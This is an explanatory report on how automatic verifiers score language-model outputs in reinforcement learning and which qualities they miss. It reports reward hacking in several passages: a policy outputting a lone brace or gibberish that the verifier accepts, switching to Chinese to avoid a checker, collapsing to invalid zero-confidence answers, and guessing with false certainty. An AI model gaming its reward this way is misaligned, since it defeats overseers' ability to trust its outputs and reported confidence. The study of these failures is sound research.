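# What automatic verifiers fail to assess in the outputs of language models trained by reward

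## How verifiers score outputs, and two ways they fall short

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of existing text, then to answer questions, write programs and follow instructions. Much of this further training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, an automatic procedure called the verifier scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more probable. The model being trained is called the policy. Some verifiers are a few lines of code that compare two numbers, while others are themselves language models. During reinforcement learning, developers have to express whatever they want from the policy through the score.

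### From prompt to update

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic training cycle as sampling several answers to each of many questions, updating the model towards the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions. When an automatic check of correctness supplies the score, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert was part of the group that coined the term. They first considered "ground truth rewards", but chose "verifiable" because a program can be correct in many ways, and a checking function can confirm that it is correct without a single reference answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were the first models to use this training successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

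One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The response lists eight primes, adds them up and puts 77 in a box, a typesetting convention that makes the answer easy to find. The verifier extracts the 77 with a short search pattern, "regardless of how the model arrived at it", and gives a reward of 1 because it matches the stored answer. A response that listed the wrong primes but still ended on 77 would also earn 1. Lambert's code example is a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, tested on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The function passes all three tests and earns full reward, although it calls itself twice at every step and would take far too long on large inputs. Both examples use outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result, whereas process rewards depend on the steps that led to it.

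The score then has to become a change in the policy. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the answers to one prompt with each other. If answer *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it in an answer with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

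Take four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well, and the advantages come out at +1, +1, −1 and −1. Now suppose that one of the two right answers rests on a valid derivation and the other on two mistakes that cancel out. Both have an advantage of +1. The mistaken steps become more probable along with the sound ones, because the formula contains nothing that could tell them apart. (Standard GRPO also divides by the length of the answer, so the tokens of a short answer move further than those of a long one. Validity doesn't enter there either.)

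How strongly a correct answer is reinforced depends on how many of the other answers in its group are also correct. If only one of the four is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and that answer gets an advantage of about +1.73. If three are right, each gets about +0.58. A lucky guess at a hard question therefore gets three times the advantage of a sound answer to a question that the policy mostly solves. If all four are right, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the reward, however much the answers differ in clarity, honesty or rigour.

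### What each kind of verifier reads

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, sorts verifiers by what they compare a response with. For this report, it is more useful to ask which parts of the response can change the score.

An answer checker finds the final answer in the response, strips off the formatting and tests whether the answer equals a stored reference. It does this by comparing strings, allowing a numerical tolerance or doing symbolic algebra. Nothing before the final answer affects the score, so the reasoning may be valid, invalid, irrelevant or missing.

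A test suite runs the program that the policy wrote and compares its results with the expected ones. It checks behaviour only on the inputs that someone thought to include. The source code, including its names, structure and duplicated passages, affects the score only if it changes that behaviour. A proof checker, by contrast, inspects the derivation itself. Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check, accepts a proof only if each step follows. As Gupta and Joshi point out, this certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

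A reward model scores the whole response. In the usual design, people compare two responses to one prompt, and developers train a language model to give the preferred response a higher score. Only that score enters the policy's training. It can in principle reflect an honest hedge or a false step, but only to the extent that the people comparing responses took such things into account and the model learned to do the same. A related type, the outcome reward model, predicts at every token whether the response will end in a right answer. Its training still doesn't supervise the reasoning, because developers copy the response's one right-or-wrong label onto every token. Lambert notes that this training captures no errors of reasoning.

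Process reward models do score the steps, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. They come closest to assessing a derivation written in ordinary prose. Lambert notes that the label reflects whether a step is correct, not whether it advances the solution, so a response can score well for true but useless statements.

A judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade an output. If the prompt contains a reference answer, the judge only has to decide whether the response agrees with it. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang et al., 2025) measured how much the reference helps. Its 1,000 questions cover general, logical and mathematical reasoning. Each has one right and one wrong response, and at least two people labeled every response. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, classified 95.8% of the responses correctly with the reference and 78.9% without it. Most of the other judges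 lost between 5 and 18 percentage points without the reference. The high accuracies that people quote for judges therefore largely measure how well they compare a response with a reference, which is easier than determining whether an answer is true.

Other judges use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the prompt, and mark each criterion as met or not met. The criteria can cover almost anything, including tone and caution, but a strength that no criterion covers adds nothing to the score.

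### Wrong verdicts

A verifier can misjudge the very property that it exists to check. A false positive is a wrong output that it accepts; a false negative is a right output that it rejects. Write ρ⁺ for the share of wrong outputs that it accepts and ρ⁻ for the share of right outputs that it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The gap between the two is

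*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

This gap is what remains after GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, leaving aside the further division by the standard deviation. With 1% false positives and 14% false negatives, *J* is 0.85, so training keeps 85% of the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. At *J* = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero it favours wrong answers. The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right, but the errors researchers find in real verifiers seldom do.

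Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited answer checkers without human graders by rewriting reference answers. If a checker rejects an answer after a rewrite that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop, the rejection is a false negative. If it accepts an answer after a rewrite that must change the meaning, such as adding one to a number, the acceptance is a false positive. Xin applied 43 rewrites in 14 categories to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

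The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent answers. Each was tested only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the percentages come from slightly different inputs, but two of the checkers were the same software library, math-verify, in different configurations, and these two disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. In math-verify's default configuration, 93.0% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, whereas earlier writers had attributed such failures to the difficulty of parsing mathematical notation. Half of the test items were whitespace and punctuation variants, which inflates that share, but the checker also rejected these variants at a much higher rate, 37.2% compared with about 3% of everything else by Xin's counts.

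Another checker in the audit never rejected a correct answer when it returned a verdict, but it crashed on 12.7% of the inputs. A crash that earns no reward has the same effect on training as a rejection. The checker also allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000. An average error rate would not reveal such a threshold.

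Xin trained no model, and policies produce odd spacing less often than it appears in a test designed to include it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used real responses to mathematical problems. They had GPT-4o label each response right or wrong against the reference, and confirmed on 1,000 examples that its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels. On the output of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, rule-based checkers were almost never wrong when they accepted an answer (precision above 99%), but they accepted on average only 86% of the right answers, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. They rejected some right answers because the units differed from those in the reference, as with 180 minutes and three hours. The checkers also did worse on stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

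Judges handle varied forms better, but they make errors of their own. Yan and colleagues picked 1,000 responses from their large pool on which five strong judges had split three to two. The best judge, GPT-4o, classified 72.6% of these correctly, only 1.7 points more than a verifier that rejected everything would have scored, because 709 of the responses were wrong. This surplus of wrong responses is consistent with Yan and colleagues' observation that the larger models tend to accept wrong answers. The survey by Gupta and Joshi reports the same tendency on a standard set of mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker made 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model in the same role made 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

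All of these figures come from audits of fixed outputs, but during training the outputs shift towards whatever the verifier accepts. Huang and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO on mathematical problems and changed only the verifier. With a rule-based checker alone, the policy averaged 55.0% over six benchmarks. When they added a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to re-examine the answers that the rules had rejected, the average rose to 57.3%, so the rules' false negatives had made training less effective.

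Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model for verification, which improved its results on a fixed test set. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it recovered 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were also more often correct. But it worked less well as a reward. As an independent check during the run, the researchers had GPT-4o grade samples from the policy, and they called this grade the oracle reward. After about 450 iterations the training reward rose sharply but the oracle reward did not, and towards the end the oracle reward fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. This is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward used in training rises while performance on the intended goal stalls or gets worse. The best checkpoint of that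 run scored 55.6%, hardly more than with the rules alone.

The fine-tuning may not be to blame. When Huang and colleagues gave empty symbols to both versions of the small model, the fine-tuned version accepted 29.5% of them and the original accepted 23.6%, yet the policy trained with the original did not exploit this weakness. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find it, so a stronger policy might have exploited it. A verifier of another design, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, accepted 0.2% of the empty symbols, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's during training.

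The evidence that Gupta and Joshi collected suggests that the damage from a verifier's error depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error at will. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%. In another experiment, accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the verifier wrongly rewarded the word "python". Policies also learn to avoid false negatives, and one began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected English. However, the evidence covers a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few of the policies exceed 32 billion parameters.

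### Qualities outside the check

Fixing all of these errors would make *J* equal 1. The checker would ignore stray full stops, treat three hours as equal to 180 minutes, and no longer accept a wrong answer because of an opening brace. In the example of the four answers, the response with two cancelling mistakes would still get an advantage of +1, because its final answer is right and the checker correctly marks it as right. The validity of the derivation is here an unmeasured quality, meaning a property that people want in the output but that does not affect the verifier's score.

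The two shortfalls differ in whether perfecting the check would fix them. A perfect version of the same check would give no wrong verdicts, but it still wouldn't measure any quality the original left out. For example, better tests of the same kind will catch a faulty program that passed because there were too few tests, but no number of input-output tests will show that a correct program is too tangled for colleagues to maintain.

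The line between wrong verdicts and unmeasured qualities depends on what the designer set out to reward. Gupta and Joshi remark that if the intended reward includes valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. Every unmeasured quality could be described this way, but that would hide a practical difference. A wrong verdict can be detected because a better judge of the same property will disagree with the verifier, as the oracle reward did after 450 iterations. This comparison can't reveal a change in a quality that neither judge measures. GPT-4o, the oracle in that experiment, compared answers with references, so its reward would have stayed in step with the training reward if only the derivations had got worse. VerifyBench has the same limit by design, since it excludes proofs and its right-or-wrong labels can't record partly correct reasoning. A judge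 could score 100% on it without assessing a single derivation. Someone has to think of an unmeasured quality and measure it separately to learn what has happened to it.

Training can also improve or worsen a quality that the score ignores, as a side effect of changing whatever earns reward. The following chapters mainly cover such unmeasured qualities: the match between stated confidence and accuracy, the validity of derivations, the connection between written reasoning and the answer, the order and timing of events, the soundness of plans, the maintainability of code, and the parts of a good answer that no rubric lists.

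## Why a quality that earns no reward can fall, drift or rise

Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of whole outputs. If the outputs that earn reward are longer on average than the others, training makes the policy's outputs longer, even though the verifier does not measure length. How an unmeasured quality changes therefore depends on how often it occurs together with the reward. A short formula gives the exact relation for an idealised form of training.

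### The covariance rule

Let π₀ be the starting policy and *r*(*y*) the reward for output *y*. The idealised trained policy is

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp(*b* *r*(*y*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At *b* = 0 this is still the starting policy, and as *b* grows, probability moves to the outputs with the highest reward. The formula has a practical origin. Developers often train for reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The policy above is the best possible one for that combined objective, and a weaker penalty corresponds to a larger *b*.

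Now let *q*(*y*) be any quality of the output, and write E[*q*] for its average over the outputs of π. The derivative of log *Z* with respect to *b* is E[*r*], so the probability of each output changes at the rate π(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − E[*r*]). Multiplying by *q*(*y*) and adding up over all outputs gives

dE[*q*]/d*b* = E[*qr*] − E[*q*]E[*r*] = Cov(*q*, *r*).

As *b* grows, the average of a quality *q* changes at a rate equal to the covariance of *q* with the reward. If *q* is the reward itself, this covariance is the variance of the reward, which is never negative, so the average reward never falls. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) derives this special case for diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator.

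If four equally likely outputs have *r* = 1, 1, 0, 0 and *q* = 0, 1, 1, 1, the average of *q* is 0.75, the average of *r* is 0.5, and the average of their product is 0.25, so the covariance is 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125. The average of *q* falls to 0.63 at *b* = 1 and 0.52 at *b* = 3, and approaches 0.5 as the policy concentrates on the two rewarded outputs. The verifier does not penalize *q*, but the quality falls because all of the unrewarded outputs have it and only half of the rewarded ones do.

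With other values of *q*, the same rewards can raise the average or leave it unchanged. If *q* = 1, 1, 1, 0, the covariance is +0.125 and the average rises from 0.75 towards 1. If *q* = 1, 0, 1, 0, the covariance is zero and the average stays at 0.5. Real training estimates its updates from small samples, so a quality with zero covariance can still drift, and the reward won't correct the drift.

For a reward of 0 or 1, the covariance between reward and quality equals *a*(1 − *a*) times the difference in average quality between rewarded and unrewarded outputs, where *a* is the share of outputs that earn the reward. Researchers can therefore predict the shift in quality before training by sampling from the starting policy, splitting the samples by reward and comparing the two groups. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with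 the user's beliefs. The shift nearly disappears when the starting policy almost always or almost never shows the behaviour, because there is then hardly any variation to select from.

When rewards have more than two levels, the covariance between the reward and a quality can change sign during training. Suppose that 80% of outputs earn 0 points, 15% earn 1 and 5% earn 2, and that only the outputs with 1 point have the quality. Its share first rises from 15% to about 27%, because 1 point is above the average, and then falls towards zero as the outputs with 2 points become more common and raise the average above 1. An early measurement may therefore not show whether the quality will eventually rise or fall. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states more generally that the proxy reward keeps rising while the true value stalls or falls, as long as the proxy's score has a positive covariance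 with itself but not with the true value.

The rule is also of little use for outputs too rare to appear in a sample. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so training never creates an entirely new output, but it can make a practically unreachable one common. Suppose that one output in a billion earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. A thousand samples from the starting policy will almost certainly miss it, but at *b* = 21 it makes up more than half of what the policy produces. Its qualities then dominate the average, regardless of the qualities of the early samples.

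When the reward is 0 or 1, the factor exp(*b* *r*) is the same for every rewarded output, so the idealised policy keeps these outputs in the same proportions as before training. If 30% of the right answers had invalid derivations before training, 30% still do afterwards. Actual training adjusts parameters that many outputs share, so that percentage can rise or fall.

### Competition for a shared resource

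The covariance rule doesn't explain why a quality would be rarer among rewarded outputs. One reason is that the quality can compete with what earns the reward. If an answer has a length limit, for example, tokens used to explain a step to the reader can't be used to check the result.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of competition in general terms. The world in the model has *L* attributes, and a human's utility rises with each of them. A constraint function *C* also rises with each attribute and must stay at or below zero, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives a machine a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest, and the machine increases the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

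Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the room this frees to increase a rewarded attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled.

Total utility can rise even when the unrewarded attributes fall to their floors. One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy contains only the first two attributes and the floors are zero. The proxy is then highest when each rewarded attribute is at 7.07 and the others are at zero, which gives a total utility of 14.1. This is a loss from the best state, which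 has 5 in each attribute and a total of 20, but a gain from a poor state with 3 in each and a total of 12.

The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact. This roughly means that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns in every attribute, with a few further conditions, are enough to ensure this. Then, for any proxy and however low a level we choose, the final utility falls below that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

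Both theorems assume that optimisation runs to completion, but a KL penalty or a limited number of steps keeps a language model closer to its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility can rise if the machine holds the omitted attributes constant. They show that it can also rise if the machine wastes nothing and the human keeps revising the proxy to contain the attributes that currently matter most, intervening before the state has moved far. The theorems also make the more basic assumption that attributes only compete. Because *C* rises with every attribute, more of an omitted attribute never makes a rewarded one easier to obtain. This is often doubtful for language models, since a valid derivation may be the most reliable way to reach a right answer.

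An older argument from economics covers both competition and help. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well, which the tests did not cover. In the model, a teacher divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the best bonus for measured results equals

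*B*₁ − *B*₂ *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂,

divided by a positive number that depends on the noise in the measurement and on the teacher's dislike of risk. *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is the corresponding effect of the unmeasured task on itself.

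If the tasks are substitutes, *C*₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. With *B*₁ = *B*₂ and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ = 0.5, the expression is half of what it would be for unrelated tasks. If the tasks are complements, so that teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, *C*₁₂ is negative and a larger bonus is justified. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a case in which the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a job done with no care is worthless. The result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk, but it assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the homeowner asks.

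*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is one of several works that connect this literature to the choice of rewards for AI systems. The parallel is loose because a policy earns no wages and does not dislike effort, but substitutes roughly correspond to a negative covariance between the quality and the reward, and complements to a positive one. The builder's unpaid care resembles the good habits that a policy has before reinforcement learning, which a strong reward for something else can displace. Teachers presumably know that they are shifting their effort, but the covariance rule does not require this knowledge, because it only describes which outputs become more probable.

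### When the verifier makes errors

The argument so far took the reward as given. Verifier errors change the reward, and therefore the covariance, in ways that depend on the kind of error.

The simplest case is a verifier that errs at random. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, assume that it flips the true verdict with fixed probabilities. With 10% false positives and 6% false negatives, the gap *J* in average reward between right and wrong outputs is 0.84. *J* also multiplies the covariance, which changes from −0.125 to −0.105 in the four-output example. Random errors therefore slow the side effects of training by the same factor as the gains in correctness. In the idealised policy, they have the same effect as a smaller *b*.

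If the verifier's errors depend on content, the covariance has a second part, between the quality and the error. A phrase or layout that leads the verifier to accept wrong outputs then becomes more common for that reason alone. Cai and colleagues assume that errors are independent of content and of what the policy samples, and for real verifiers they treat the two error rates as averages. They also note that GRPO normalises rewards within each group, which cancels any simple rescaling meant to undo the noise, so their correction must adjust the weight of each update instead.

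Experiments support the rule only in part. In a code-generation study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, policies learned more slowly as *J* fell and collapsed when it was negative. But the rule treats false negatives and false positives alike, and at the same *J* of 0.3, a policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The Llama model collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of the rewards, although *J* was 0.4, a value at which the rule predicts slow learning rather than failure.

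Errors that depend on content can make the reward rise while correctness falls. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a right output, and they model training as gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, without sampling noise. Let *p* be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and *h* the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of right outputs is *p*(1 − *h*), and it changes at the rate

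(1 − *h*) d*p*/d*t* − *p* d*h*/d*t*.

The first term is the gain from a higher acceptance rate, and the second is the loss from a larger share of accepted outputs being wrong. If acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while *h* rises from 30% to 60%, the share of right outputs falls from 35% to 32%.

Under the idealised policy *h* would stay constant. In gradient flow it can change, because an update that favours one kind of output also affects the others through the parameters they share. For right outputs (G), wrongly accepted ones (H) and rejected ones (N), let *s* be the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the group fastest. Moya and colleagues prove that *h* grows exactly when

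(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *h* ‖*s*_H − *s*_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive when the changes that favour right outputs over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted outputs over right ones. It can also be negative, which holds *h* down. The second term is never negative and grows with *h*, because wrongly accepted outputs contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs.

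The share of accepted outputs that are wrong at the start can therefore decide whether correctness rises or falls. In a small simulated problem, correctness and reward both improved when that share was 10%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Moya and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The researchers had deliberately made this setting vulnerable by first fine-tuning the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were wrong answers that the verifier would accept.

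They also prove that a monitor can't detect the problem from the training record alone, because the outputs, verdicts and gradients have the same distribution whether all accepted outputs are right or many are wrong. Outside information helps. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers against the truth and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of the test answers were correct.

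Moya and colleagues write about wrong answers, but their proofs require only that the accepted outputs be divided into two groups. These could also be right answers with valid derivations and right answers with invalid ones. The same inequality then determines whether invalid derivations become more common, even though the verifier makes no error by its own standard. The training record is equally uninformative in this case.

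Some errors do no damage at all. Wahi mentions the simplest, a verifier that adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, find others, and some that help. They too use gradient flow, for a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a neural network. When the outputs have no features in common, the log-weight of output *y* grows at the rate

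π(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − E[*r*]).

An output with a below-average reward becomes less probable, so an error in that reward rarely matters unless the output is actually the best one. An error on a very improbable output also has little effect, because π(*y*) multiplies it, though the longer the training, the more improbable the output must be for the proof to hold. The factor π(*y*) also affects unmeasured qualities, because when two outputs have the same reward, the more common one gains probability faster, and its qualities become more common with it.

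Some verifier errors help training because a common, mediocre output can slow it down. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.638, so the log-weight of the mediocre output at first grows about 176 times as fast as that of the best one. The policy concentrates on the mediocre output and then takes a long time to leave it. If the verifier wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best output is rare enough at the start.

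They tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each contained two formal requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the strict reward could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included cases where partial credit succeeded and the strict reward failed. The theory also helps only a little in choosing a reward model. When the researchers adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore errors they classed as harmless, it usually became better at predicting which of 13 reward models would improve a policy most, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

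## Confidence and refusal under right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of guessing the answer to a question correctly. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, a guess gets 0.2 on average and "I don't know" gets 0. Presenting the guess as certain doesn't lower the reward, because an answer checker doesn't score stated confidence. In a GRPO group of one correct guess, three wrong answers and one "I don't know", the correct guess gets an advantage of +2, while "I don't know" gets −0.5, the same as each wrong answer.

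### The argument that grading rewards guessing

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) applied this reasoning to hallucinations, meaning untrue answers that a model gives with confidence. OpenAI argued that hallucinations persist because standard training and evaluation reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. The research paper behind the post, of the same title, contains a short proof for right-or-wrong grading. Every grader gives 0 to an abstention and 1 to at least one substantive answer. Some answer must have a positive chance of being right, even when it is unclear which one is right, so its expected score is above zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best response, even if the best guess has only one chance in a thousand of being right.

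The paper also reviews the benchmarks on popular leaderboards and finds that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that it gives very little. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument two months later and lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give none, including GPQA and SWE-bench.

One reply, in The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, was that none of this was new. The dates of two earlier papers support that. In May 2025, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) had already attributed a loss of refusals to the reward, and in July *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had attributed overconfidence to it.

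A more serious limitation is that the proof identifies the best response under a grading rule but not how close training brings a policy to giving that response. Benchmark scores also affect a model only if developers choose their training methods to raise those scores. Training experiments with a right-or-wrong reward provide more direct evidence.

The proof also no longer holds once wrong answers lose points. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1 point, answering is worthwhile when *p* is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3 points, when it is above 75%. But a fixed penalty builds a single level of caution into the policy, and a doctor may want a different level from someone doing a quiz. If the policy instead gave an accurate probability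 with each answer, readers could set their own threshold.

### Paying for an honest probability

A model's stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. To calculate it, researchers group answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a model states 90% confidence for each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the error is 0.30.

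A policy that was right 60% of the time and always stated 60% confidence would have a calibration error of 0, but no one could use its stated confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the confidence doesn't help separate the two. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is sensitive both to poor calibration and to poor separation of right answers from wrong ones.

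Damani and colleagues put the Brier score into the reward and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The policy writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1 for a right answer and *c* = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

For an answer with a chance *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

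*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero when the stated confidence *q* equals the true chance *p* of being right, and it grows as *q* moves away from *p*. When *p* = 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for *q* = 0.6 and 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 for *q* = 1. When *p* = 0.2, it is 0.04 for *q* = 0.2 but −0.60 for *q* = 1. The first term rises with *p*, so the policy still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

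One might worry that a policy would instead give answers that are certain to be wrong, state zero confidence and so avoid any calibration penalty. This earns exactly 0, which is less than an honest attempt with any chance of success. But the result depends on the choice of penalty. The logarithmic score, another common choice, charges −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. Like the Brier score it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability minimises the expected penalty. An honest attempt then earns

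*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

on average. At a 20% chance this is about −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence still earns 0. Honest attempts become the better choice only above a chance of about 65%.

Let *S*(*p*, 1) and *S*(*p*, 0) be the penalties on a right and a wrong answer at stated confidence *p*, and let λ be the reward for being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a better answer always earns at least as much as a worse one if and only if *S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0) ≤ λ for every *p*. For the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2*p*, so λ = 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no finite λ is enough.

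Damani and colleagues tested this on a deliberately uncertain task. Qwen2.5-7B received up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Under the logarithmic score, the model soon gave the invalid answer almost every time, with an accuracy of 0% and a calibration error of 0. Under the Brier score, it reached 34.4% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.02. On a realistic question-answering task, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not collapse into invalid answers, but it was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the Brier version and slightly less well calibrated. The researchers suspect that collapse depends on the data and model size.

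The Brier score also fails if it is the whole reward. When the researchers removed the reward for correctness, the policy became perfectly calibrated but useless, because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

### Overconfidence before and after training

In the main experiment, the researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation and without a KL penalty, on two kinds of data. The first was 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The second was 15,000 math problems from the Big-Math collection, all with numerical answers so that the answer checker would make few errors. The researchers also tested each policy on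 benchmarks outside its training domain, six after HotpotQA and five after mathematics.

| Training data | Reward | Accuracy in domain | Calibration error in domain | Accuracy out of domain | Calibration error out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | none (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
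| Mathematics | none (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

After right-or-wrong training on HotpotQA, the policy was wrong on 37% of in-domain questions and had a calibration error of 0.37. The two figures match because its stated confidence was almost always near 100%. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR gave nearly the same accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69.

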